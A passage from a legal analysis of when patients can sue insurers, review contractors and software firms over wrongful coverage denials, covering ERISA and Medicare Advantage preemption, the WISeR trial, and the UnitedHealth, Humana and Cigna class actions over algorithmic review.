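The U.S. Supreme Court then decided a case in which one doctor both treated the patient and decided what her plan would cover. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), Cynthia Herdrich had an inflamed mass in her abdomen. Her doctor, Lori Pegram, was one of the physicians who owned her HMO. Pegram made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a facility the HMO staffed, and Herdrich's appendix burst in the meantime. Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice under state law. She also argued that the HMO's bonuses to its doctors for saving money breached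 its duty as a fiduciary, meaning someone who must act in the members' interest. The Court rejected that claim because Pegram's treatment and coverage decisions were inseparable, and Congress had not meant to make doctors fiduciaries when they make such mixed decisions.

Lawyers for patients argued that any refusal of care as medically unnecessary mixes a coverage decision with a medical one, and that if mixed decisions fall outside ERISA, patients should be able to sue over them in state court. Several federal appeals courts accepted some version of this argument.

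### The test since 2004

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004) ended this route for most patients. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed Vioxx for arthritis, but Aetna refused to pay for it. Davila took another painkiller, Naprosyn, and allegedly had a reaction that put him in the hospital. After Ruby Calad had major surgery, a Cigna discharge nurse refused to approve more than one day in the hospital, against the advice of Calad's doctor. Calad had complications and had to return. Both patients had employer coverage and sued under the Texas ordinary-care statute.

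Under the Court's test, ERISA preempts a state-law claim if the patient could at some point have sued for the benefit under ERISA and the insurer's conduct breached no legal duty independent of ERISA and the plan. Davila and Calad met the first condition because each complained only of a refusal to cover care. On the second, the justices found that the Texas duty depended on the plan. Under Texas law, an insurer that correctly refuses an excluded treatment has not caused the patient's injury, because the plan's limits caused it. A court therefore has to decide what the plan covered before it can decide whether the insurer is liable under Texas law.

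The justices unanimously read *Pegram* as a case about treating doctors and their employers. Aetna and Cigna were neither, so their refusals were pure coverage decisions, no matter how much medical judgment they involved. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, compared the insurers to trustees of a medical fund, who also need medical judgment to decide what to pay for.

The U.S. Supreme Court said the patients could have paid for the care and claimed the money back, or asked a federal judge for a quick injunction. Calad would have had about a day to get one. Paying first may work for a patient who needs a few weeks of pills, but it is little help to a family facing weeks of hospital or nursing bills.

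Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that precedent required the result but called for a change. She described the outcome of the Court's broad reading of preemption and narrow reading of ERISA's remedies as a "regulatory vacuum", a phrase from a lower court. She noted a government suggestion that the equitable-relief clause might allow some money awards against fiduciaries. The Court gave that idea some support in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), a pension case, but lower courts have since disagreed about how far it goes. In *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023), a mother sued for money after her son's employer plan refused to cover a heart transplant and he died. The federal appeals court in Virginia held that she could not recover, as a plan benefit, the cost of the transplant he never had, and that the equitable clause allowed her to recover only money traceable to particular funds.

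### Is a denial treatment or coverage?

After these cases, a patient with employer coverage can sue in state court over a treatment decision, while ERISA governs a coverage decision. The trial judge in Davila's case had already drawn this line between the quality of medical care and the administration of benefits, according to *Aetna Health, Inc. v. Davila*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court.

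A denial for lack of medical necessity is both a coverage decision and a medical one. A reviewer who refuses more days in a nursing facility has to judge how strong the patient is and whether she can manage at home, as her own doctor does before discharging her. The court in *Corcoran* acknowledged this overlap, and the Arizona and Missouri courts relied on it when they let medical boards investigate insurers' doctors.

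The justices did not deny any of this. The line they drew depends on who made the decision and in what role, not on its medical content. The hip-fracture patient could claim the full $200,000 from her own doctor for carelessly sending her home, but not from an insurer running an employer's plan that reached the same careless conclusion from the same chart. The best argument for this distinction is that it lets employers offer one plan across the country at a predictable cost. That is a serious argument, but it justifies limiting damages better than eliminating them.

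Using software does not obviously change whether a decision counts as one about coverage or treatment. An insurer that uses a prediction to end coverage is still deciding coverage. If the insurer also employs the treating doctor, and the doctor relies on the same prediction to discharge the patient, the case looks more like *Pegram* and the malpractice claim should survive. A developer sued over an employer plan's denial would probably argue that ERISA preempts the suit too. Judge King noted that every appeals court to consider the question had allowed preemption of claims against defendants who were not fiduciaries, though none of those defendants was a software firm.

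### Medicare Advantage and the clause Congress widened

Medicare Advantage has its own preemption clause. Under the 1997 version, federal standards for these plans displaced a state law only if it was inconsistent with them. Congress dropped that condition in 2003, in a section headed "Avoiding duplicative State regulation". Federal standards now "supersede any State law or regulation" with respect to the plans, except laws on licensing and plan solvency.

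The federal appeals court for the western states interpreted the new wording in *Uhm v. Humana* (2010). Do Sung Uhm and his wife had joined Humana's Medicare drug plan, which falls under an identical clause. They said they paid for coverage but never received what they needed to use it, and had to buy their medicines themselves. The court treated their contract claim as a claim for benefits, which they had to take through Medicare's appeals process before suing. It held that their fraud and consumer-protection claims were preempted because federal rules already governed what a plan could tell its customers.

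The case closest to the hip-fracture patient's came from California. Larry Quishenberry's 85-year-old father broke his hip and went to a skilled nursing facility under a UnitedHealthcare plan. According to the son's complaint, his father developed severe pressure sores there, left after about 24 days, and died at home. Medicare covers up to 100 days of skilled nursing care when the patient needs it. Quishenberry sued for negligence, wrongful death and elder abuse. He alleged that the insurer and the medical group managing the benefits encouraged early discharges to save money, and that the facility and a doctor, following their practices, falsely told his father that his coverage had run out.

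In *Quishenberry v. UnitedHealthcare, Inc*, Justice Groban (2023) held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that federal law preempted the claims against the insurer and the medical group. The court rejected the son's argument that his state claims survived because they only repeated Medicare's own requirements. That argument works for medical devices, where Congress displaced only state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, but the Medicare Advantage clause has no such limit. The court also rejected his arguments that the clause covered only statutes and regulations, not judge-made law, and that it spared general laws such as the Elder Abuse Act. It disapproved two earlier California decisions that had accepted these last two arguments in part.

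The son's remaining argument was that he was suing over treatment. The justices reasoned that a jury could not find the insurer liable without deciding whether his father qualified for the other 76 days under Medicare's criteria, such as needing daily skilled care that only a facility could practically provide.

To show that the denial was wrongful, the hip-fracture patient has to show that Medicare entitled her to more days, but the federal standards displace a claim that depends on that entitlement. She may do better with a claim that a court can decide without applying Medicare's coverage rules, such as the claim in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* that the insurer promised human review and did not provide it.

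The preemption has limits. Quishenberry had settled with the nursing facility, and his claim against the doctor was not part of the appeal. California's attorney general warned the court not to give plans blanket immunity from the state's health and safety laws, and Justice Groban agreed that the ruling did not. The decision binds only California's courts, but he cited state courts in Nevada and Indiana and several federal appeals courts that read the clause in broadly the same way.

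### Medicare's appeals come first

A claim that survives preemption can still fail if the patient sues too early. A patient who wants Medicare benefits must finish the administrative appeals before she sues, a requirement called exhaustion. In Medicare Advantage, if the independent reviewer also rules against her, she must appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council before she can go to federal court. The administrative law judge and the court hear only disputes above a minimum amount.

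Federal rules provide a faster appeal when a plan ends nursing-facility coverage. The plan must give at least two days' notice, and an independent reviewer can decide within days. This is the hip-fracture patient's most valuable right because it is the one most likely to keep her in the facility before she falls. After the fall, the slower appeals can get her only the missing days of care or their cost.

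Patients have tried to avoid exhaustion by suing for an injury instead of a benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Ringer* (1984) that a claim "inextricably intertwined" with one for benefits must still go through the appeals. But the California Supreme Court, in *McCall v. PacifiCare* (2001), let a man with lung disease sue a Medicare HMO for damages because he wasn't essentially seeking payment of a Medicare claim. Congress widened the preemption clause two years later, so a patient who gets past exhaustion under *McCall* now faces preemption under *Quishenberry*.

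### Injured workers

Under workers' compensation, a worker hurt on the job gets treatment and other benefits without proving fault, and in return gives up the right to sue the employer for damages. In *King v. CompPartners, Inc.* (2018), the California Supreme Court extended the employer's protection from suit to outside firms that review treatment requests and to their doctors.

Kirk King hurt his back at work in 2008. The chronic pain led to anxiety and depression, for which he took Klonopin. In July 2013 Naresh Sharma, an anesthesiologist working for the review firm CompPartners, decided that the Klonopin was not medically necessary. Stopping the drug suddenly can be dangerous, but Sharma neither approved a gradual reduction nor warned King of the risk. King stopped taking it at once and had four seizures.

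A lower court had allowed King to pursue a claim for failure to warn. The justices rejected it because the harm arose from a review process that state law requires employers to set up, and the reviewer was acting in the employer's place. King and his wife added in their briefs that a nurse had drafted the decision and that Sharma had signed it without reading the medical records or calling the prescribing doctor. The court said that even this would not change the outcome. A worker's suit would presumably also fail if a doctor had merely signed a program's recommendation, although the court left room for suits over extreme and outrageous conduct.

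King had one advantage over Florence Corcoran in that his employer owed him benefits for his seizures, which counted as a consequence of his work injury. The state can also fine a review firm that breaks the rules, and the medical board can discipline its doctors. In a separate opinion, Justice Goodwin Liu doubted that such measures gave reviewers enough reason to be careful and suggested that the legislature look into it. The California Supreme Court accepted that damages would make reviewers more careful but thought the legislature should decide whether to allow them.

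### Public programs and the right to an explanation

When a state agency runs the program, the main obstacle is immunity. The Constitution generally prevents people from suing a state for damages in federal court without the state's consent. Patients can still ask a judge to order state officials to obey the Constitution from now on. They can also sue officials personally for damages, but officials have qualified immunity unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

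These suits usually rest on due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow a fair procedure before taking away something a person has a right to. For a Medicaid recipient, that means at least a notice explaining the cut and a hearing to contest it. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled adults in Idaho challenged the formula the state used to set their budgets for home and community care. Idaho at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it gathered to build the formula because they contained errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, and the state later agreed in a settlement to replace it.

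Arkansas adopted an algorithm in 2016 to set the hours of home care for disabled and older people, which nurses had previously set using their own judgment. Many recipients lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's highest court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the cuts for the people who sued. The trial judge barred the algorithm in 2018 because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. The state remained free to adopt another algorithm if it gave proper notice.

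Both suits changed how a state treated thousands of people, which an individual damages award seldom does. But neither order compensated anyone for the months they went without enough care. Some Arkansas recipients sued officials personally over inadequate notices, and in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022) a federal appeals court let part of that case continue.

ERISA and the Medicare Advantage clause do not cover a private insurer when it runs a Medicaid plan, so a patient may be able to sue it under the state's ordinary negligence law, though the state may limit suits against its contractors.

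### The trial of AI review in traditional Medicare

The question of contractors is most pressing in traditional Medicare, where a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026. Under the trial, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections into the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Six private technology companies do the reviews. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI and requires a human clinician to review every denial.

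CMS pays each WISeR company a percentage of the savings attributed to its work. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, the pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. By contrast, CMS reimburses the usual Medicare claims contractors for the cost of their reviews. A WISeR company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS reduces the pay of companies that score badly on quality. But if patients in the trial appeal as rarely as those in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its share of the savings from most of its wrongful denials.

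The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that document delays, denials and reports of patient harm. In letters released in October, CMS told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though the limit was three. It told the Arizona company, Zyter, that providers and patients had received no letters. It also questioned whether denials by Virtix Health, the Washington state company, followed the program's guidance. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems during a rushed start.

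The letters cover only the first three months, and Hanson notes that they do not establish that patients lost care they needed. Sixteen hospitals in Washington state told their trade association in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. A study by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found that use of the affected services dropped immediately (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The drop could mean less waste or less necessary care, and the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study cannot determine which.

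In early December 2026 the trial was still running and was due to end on December 31, 2031. The Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a resolution to end it. The House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding it in June, but that spending bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the trial going expires on December 11, so Congress has another chance to cut off its funding. The GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress for review before it took effect.

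No court has decided who is liable for a wrongful denial in the Medicare trial. A patient can appeal within Medicare and eventually ask a federal court for the benefit, but federal law bars her from suing the United States or its officials for damages on a claim that arises under Medicare. She has a better chance against the company that refused the request, because neither ERISA nor the Medicare Advantage clause protects it. The company would probably argue that it acted for the government. Courts have let contractors that process Medicare claims share the government's immunity, and contractors in general can escape liability for carrying out the government's lawful instructions.

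That defense is weaker for a company that ignored its instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to protect a contractor that allegedly violated both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. CMS's letters could help a patient make that argument against a company whose denials departed from the program's rules. She could add that a company paid a share of the savings has a financial stake in refusing care, unlike an ordinary claims processor. The GAO found that the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. A patient could cite this finding to argue that a company owes her a duty of care in its decisions, and the company could cite it to argue that it stands in Medicare's place.

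### What the hip-fracture patient could claim

The table shows how these rules apply to the patient's fall under each kind of coverage. The last row is hypothetical because the trial does not cover nursing-facility stays. Whatever her coverage, she may also have a malpractice claim against her treating doctor or the facility if either carelessly sent her home.

| Coverage | Available claim | Available remedy | Likely defendant |
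|---|---|---|---|
| Policy she bought herself | Careless review, bad faith or breach of the policy | Damages for the fall, where state law recognizes the duty | Insurer, review contractor or reviewer |
| Private employer's plan | ERISA suit for benefits or an injunction | More days, or their cost if she paid for them | The plan, or the insurer that runs it |
| Medicare Advantage, her actual coverage | Medicare appeals, then federal court | More days, or their cost if she paid for them | Insurer in the early appeals; the US health secretary in court |
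| Workers' compensation, if she broke her hip at work in California | Independent medical review, and a benefits claim for the fall | Treatment and disability payments, without proof of fault | Employer or its insurer |
| Medicaid run directly by a state | Agency hearing, then a due-process suit | Restored care and a proper notice; rarely damages | State officials |
| Traditional Medicare with WISeR review | Medicare appeals; an untested negligence suit | The benefit; damages only if a court rejects the company's immunity | US health secretary; possibly the technology company |

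## Claims that the insurer broke its promise of human review

Federal law blocks most suits by patients with Medicare Advantage or employer plans who accuse their insurers of deciding their cases carelessly. Since 2023, patients' lawyers have tried a narrower claim, that an insurer broke its promise if its policy documents said doctors or clinical staff would decide what it covers and a program made the decision instead. A court may be able to rule on that claim without deciding whether the patient needed the care. The hip-fracture patient could bring it even if 16 days in the nursing facility had been enough for her.

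### How these claims differ from negligence

A claim for breach of contract depends only on whether the insurer did what it promised, whereas in a negligence case the law sets the standard of care regardless of what the policy says. The usual remedy for breach is the value of what was promised, which seldom includes compensation for pain or distress. Contracts also carry an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. An insurer can break it without violating any particular clause.

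Many states go further and let a policyholder sue in tort for bad faith. She has to show that the insurer refused her claim unreasonably and, in some states, that it knew the refusal was unreasonable or ignored that it was. Ordinary carelessness is usually not enough. If she wins, a jury can award damages for distress and sometimes add punitive damages to punish the insurer.

Under ERISA, whoever decides claims for an employer's plan has a fiduciary duty to act in the members' interest and follow the plan's documents. A member can ask a judge to stop a practice that departs from those documents.

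### Three class actions over two programs

Three proposed class actions, in which a few plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position, have tested these claims against insurers that used software. Patients and their families filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota in November 2023, and *Estate of Barrows v. Humana* followed in Kentucky a month later. Both concern nH Predict, the tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, concerns PxDx, which compares procedures with diagnoses.

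The main rulings so far came on motions to dismiss, the insurers' early requests to end the cases. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy. The rulings therefore settle what patients can sue for but, except on one point in the Cigna case, not how the insurers used the programs.

| Claim | Lokken (UnitedHealth) | Barrows (Humana) | Kisting-Leung (Cigna) |
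|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes forward | Goes forward | Not brought |
| Implied covenant of good faith | Goes forward | Goes forward | Not brought |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | Goes forward | Not brought |
| Fraud | Not brought | Goes forward | Not brought |
| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | Dismissed | Not brought |
| State insurance and competition statutes | Dismissed | Dismissed | Goes forward for two of six plaintiffs |
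| ERISA fiduciary duty | Not brought | Not brought | Goes forward for three of six plaintiffs |
| ERISA benefits | Not brought | Not brought | Dismissed, with permission to try again |

### The words in UnitedHealth's policy

UnitedHealth Group accepts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Gene Lokken of Wisconsin entered a hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle and was having physical therapy that July. The company then refused to cover further care, and appeals on his behalf failed. Lokken has since died. His estate and the other plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians, regardless of what treating doctors recommended, and threatened to fire employees who departed from the tool's estimates.

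The contract claims rest on one sentence in which UnitedHealth told members, in its policy documents, that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services" they receive. UnitedHealth did not mention artificial intelligence.

Judge John Tunheim ruled on UnitedHealth's motion in February 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He first considered Medicare's rule that patients must finish their appeals before they sue. He held that the rule applied because all the claims arose from refused benefits, and no plaintiff had completed the four levels of appeal. But a judge can excuse patients from finishing, after considering whether the suit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether the appeals would be futile. Tunheim thought the suit was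 not separate, but he found the other two reasons sufficient to excuse the plaintiffs.

The harm was irreparable because patients who lost coverage had to pay for care themselves or go without it, and some who went without allegedly got worse or died. Paying the benefit later would not undo that. The appeals looked futile because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial when a patient won, so she had to start again, and that it paid the claim in the few cases that neared the last level, which ended the appeal before a court could review it. UnitedHealth denies both allegations and still lists the patients' failure to finish their appeals among its defenses.

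Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because Medicare's rules displaced them. The bad-faith claim would have required a jury to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable, and federal regulations already govern how Medicare Advantage insurers make coverage decisions. The claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes failed for the same reason, and the unjust-enrichment claim depended on which payments UnitedHealth owed. The two contract claims survived because a court would only have to compare what the company did with what it had written.

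UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to reconsider. He declined but confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the terms in the coverage documents. The plaintiffs therefore cannot use those claims to argue that Medicare's own rules entitled them to more care.

UnitedHealth's account of the tool has shifted a little. In a 2024 brief, it denied any use of nH Predict, according to Tunheim's opinion. In later arguments, it said that use of the tool began on July 1, 2019, and that its subsidiary naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals. UnitedHealth consistently disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, calling the idea a "faulty premise". The 2024 denial makes sense if it meant only that the tool does not make these decisions. No court has yet decided whether it does.

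The promise is also loosely worded. "Clinical Services Staff" could include the nurses and therapists who coordinate care, so UnitedHealth can argue that it kept its promise if one of them consulted the estimate and then decided. The plaintiffs' allegation that employees risked being fired for departing from the estimate matters here because, if true, those employees had little say in the decision.

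### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

In September 2026, social media posts again announced as breaking news that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that had a 90 percent error rate. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the story dated from 2023.

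The Lokken plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90 percent of their appeals against denials, and infer from this that UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate. UnitedHealth responds that the figure appears to describe Medicare Advantage as a whole, not its own denials. The Barrows plaintiffs use the same figure against Humana, which gives UnitedHealth's reading some support.

Even if the number is right for UnitedHealth, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it is not an error rate. A wrong denial is also not necessarily the tool's mistake, because a person may have misread the file or never received it. Measuring the tool's errors would require comparing its estimates with how long patients needed care.

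### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

After the February 2025 ruling, UnitedHealth asked to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. In March 2026 she decided what the company must produce (*Order*, 2026).

Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents from 2017 onward about nH Predict, including its goals, its expected benefits and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth also had to name the people who developed the tool and the members of its internal AI review board. It had to produce records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, as well as evaluations, pay and discipline records for the employees who recommend how much care to cover after a hospital stay. To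 explain why the years before 2019 were relevant, Elkins cited a 2024 Senate report on the company's denial rate for such care, which more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because the company adopted both together, the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

Elkins was not persuaded that nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines were relevant to a contract claim, so UnitedHealth did not have to produce them. The plaintiffs have to prove who made the decisions. They could do that without showing that any of the tool's estimates were wrong, so a verdict for them would not settle whether the tool works.

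UnitedHealth said it could not meet the March 30 deadline because the records went back nearly nine years, and Elkins gave it until April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

### Humana and the price of individual review

Humana's members make similar allegations. They say that Humana promised to assess each patient individually and then relied on nH Predict, disciplined or fired employees who departed from it, and refused to show patients the tool's reports. They describe UnitedHealth's naviHealth as Humana's contractor. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal, and five more after a later hospital stay.

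The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued in August, let four of the plaintiffs' eight claims go forward. The plaintiffs had conceded that federal law displaced three of the others, including bad faith. Humana had argued that its Evidence of Coverage, the booklet that sets out a member's benefits, is not a contract. The judge rejected this argument because Humana describes it, in the booklet itself, as "part of our contract with you".

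Tunheim thought every claim grew out of a refused benefit, but the Kentucky judge concluded that most of the claims before her did not, because the plaintiffs could prove them without showing that any denial was wrong. As she read the complaint, members had paid premiums for an individual assessment and received a cheaper automated one. On that reading, even someone who never asked Humana to cover anything has a claim, and the proposed class for the contract claims includes everyone who bought the product. Like Tunheim, she excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals.

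Her reading also explains why the claim for unjust enrichment, which seeks the return of money that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep, fared better than in Minnesota. The Lokken plaintiffs had based theirs on medical payments that UnitedHealth owed, which Medicare's rules determine, while the Barrows plaintiffs based theirs on premiums. One sentence near the end of the opinion describes the Barrows claim as preempted, but the judge had explained at length why it was not, and her formal order, which governs, lists it among the claims that may proceed.

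The plaintiffs claim that Humana committed fraud by selling policies without disclosing that an algorithm would decide coverage. They must prove that Humana had a duty to disclose this and that, had they known, they would have paid less or bought nothing. Humana argued that such a duty could come only from Medicare's rules, which would make the claim a federal matter. The judge disagreed, reasoning that she only had to decide whether Humana had misled members in its own contract.

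Humana answered the complaint in September 2025. As of late August 2026, the latest filing Georgetown Law listed in the case was a July 17 scheduling order.

### Cigna and the doctor who pushes the button

The Cigna plaintiffs belong to employer health plans, so they sued under ERISA. They allege that PxDx lets Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches without opening a patient's file. They say doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

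Cigna's policies stated that a medical director decides whether care is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that defense in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025). He held that, even under the lenient standard judges often apply in ERISA cases, Cigna could not interpret that provision to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". If the plaintiffs prove their allegations, Cigna breached its fiduciary duty.

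Three of the six plaintiffs could not bring that claim because they lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. In a sworn statement, Cigna medical officer Julie Kessel said that every patient refused through PxDx receives a separate letter and that Cigna had sent none to these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely hides its use of the program but offered no evidence. Drozd therefore accepted that PxDx had not handled the three plaintiffs' insurance claims and so had not injured them. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named and whose ultrasound Cigna had refused to cover.

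Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016 but says he did not learn that Cigna used it on patients' claims until he read a ProPublica article in 2023. By then his plan's three-year limit had barred his claim for the benefit. His fiduciary claim survived because its time limit can depend on what a member actually knew.

Drozd also let two plaintiffs sue under California's unfair-competition law, based on a state statute that allows only licensed clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that this statute regulates insurance, which ERISA leaves to the states. The ruling may not hold up, because Drozd did not consider whether ERISA's list of remedies excludes such a suit, the ground on which the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Davila*. Cigna had not raised that argument.

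By August 2026, only Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the two sides were sharing depositions with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a Connecticut class action that also concerns PxDx. Both sides asked Drozd to move the plaintiffs' request for class status from October 15, the date set in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026), to October 29. The trial is set for November 30, 2027.

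### Refunds for everyone, little for the injured

These claims compensate injured patients poorly. Suppose the hip-fracture patient pays her plan $30 a month, and a jury decides the plan was worth a fifth less without human review. Her refund would be $72 a year, while her fall did $200,000 of harm. A neighbor on the same plan who never saw a doctor would get the same $72. Many Medicare Advantage members pay their plan no premium beyond what they pay for Medicare itself, and it's hard to see what a court would refund to them. But across a million members who do pay, the insurer would owe $72 million a year, which gives it a reason to keep the promise even though most of the money would go to people it did not hurt.

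The Lokken plaintiffs call this loss a "price premium". In the alternative, they ask for compensatory damages for the broken terms (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Those damages could in principle cover the cost of lost care, or an injury. But to connect her fall with the broken promise, the hip-fracture patient would have to show that a physician would have kept her in the facility. UnitedHealth would reply that this depends on what Medicare covers, the question that defeated the bad-faith claim. Seeking damages for her injury would also make the contract claim more like the suits that federal law blocks.

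On September 4, 2026, UnitedHealth also challenged the refund by adding a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, a rule that courts should not recalculate a price a company has filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS every year, and their premiums are based on those bids. If the doctrine applies, a jury can't decide that members should have paid less.

The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise the defense, since it had known about their theory of damages since 2023. They also cited a 2023 decision by Tunheim's court that the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer had never disclosed to the agency. Whether UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict could therefore determine whether the doctrine protects it. At a hearing on September 1, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to raise the new defense and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for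 naming experts to October 14, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She did not rule on whether the defense is correct. The newest filing on Georgetown Law's list, last updated in mid-October, was another scheduling order, dated September 18.

UnitedHealth also pleads in its answer that the patients' own fault or the acts of third parties caused any harm. It does not name the third parties, but treating doctors and nursing facilities are the obvious candidates.

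A bad-faith verdict can be far larger. In *Fox v. Health Net* (1993), a California jury awarded about $89 million, of which $77 million was punitive, over the insurer's refusal to pay for high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for Nelene Fox, who had advanced breast cancer. Health Net considered the treatment experimental. Her family raised the money and she had the transplant, but she died before the trial. Her lawyers told the jury that Health Net paid bonuses to executives who held down costs. The parties later settled for a smaller, undisclosed sum.

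The jurors in *Fox* judged the refusal and the motives behind it, and did not have to find that anyone broke a promise about who would decide. In many states, patients who buy their own policies can still ask a jury to judge a refusal this way, and so can some members of government employers' plans, which ERISA does not govern. Florence Corcoran, whose employer's plan refused her a hospital bed, could not, and neither can the Lokken plaintiffs. But juries can be wrong about medicine. Large trials reported by 2000 found that patients who received the treatment Fox wanted lived no longer than those who received standard chemotherapy.

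### How an insurer could rewrite the promise

Medicare Advantage plans issue new coverage documents every year, so UnitedHealth could drop the sentence about physicians from the next edition or add that software may help its staff decide. Members would keep their claims for earlier years but would have no such promise to enforce in later ones. Medicare's rules on how insurers review care would still apply, and CMS could punish a plan that ignored them, but an injured patient could not use them to claim damages. Contract claims therefore give a cautious insurer a reason to promise less human review, even though patients need more of it.

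An insurer that deletes its promise of human review and says nothing about software could still face a fraud claim like the one against Humana, which rests on what the company failed to tell buyers. Plainly disclosing the software is safer for the insurer, but it would help patients only if they could compare plans on this point and switch. A person choosing a plan at 65 is unlikely to know how automated review will affect her at 78.

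California law protects some patients even if their insurer rewrites the policy. Drozd held that the state's requirement of a licensed clinician limits what insurers and customers can agree to, so people there can no longer accept automated denials "in exchange for a lower premium". But state insurance law generally doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Federal standards would probably displace the rule in Medicare Advantage, as they displaced the state statutes in *Lokken*.

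## The learned-intermediary doctrine and the doctor between software and patient

An outside software firm usually promises nothing to the patients whose requests pass through its product, so the contract claims against UnitedHealth and Humana don't apply to it. A patient could instead accuse the firm of failing to warn how unreliable its predictions can be. The firm would probably answer with the learned-intermediary doctrine, a rule from drug law under which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes it. The doctor is the learned intermediary, a professional whose informed judgment stands between the maker and the patient. The firm could argue that the doctor who signs a denial has the same role.

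### How the rule began

Manufacturers ordinarily have to warn the people who use their products. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) traces the exception for prescription drugs to a 1940s New York case, *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*. The name "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), which the drug company lost in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years. The drug permanently damaged her eyesight, a rare side effect that a medical journal first described almost a year after she began. In June 1960 the manufacturer, Sterling, added the risk to its product card, a summary that its sales staff gave to doctors, but there was testimony that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. Sterling did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, the month after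 Cornish stopped taking the drug, and she won $80,000 from the company.

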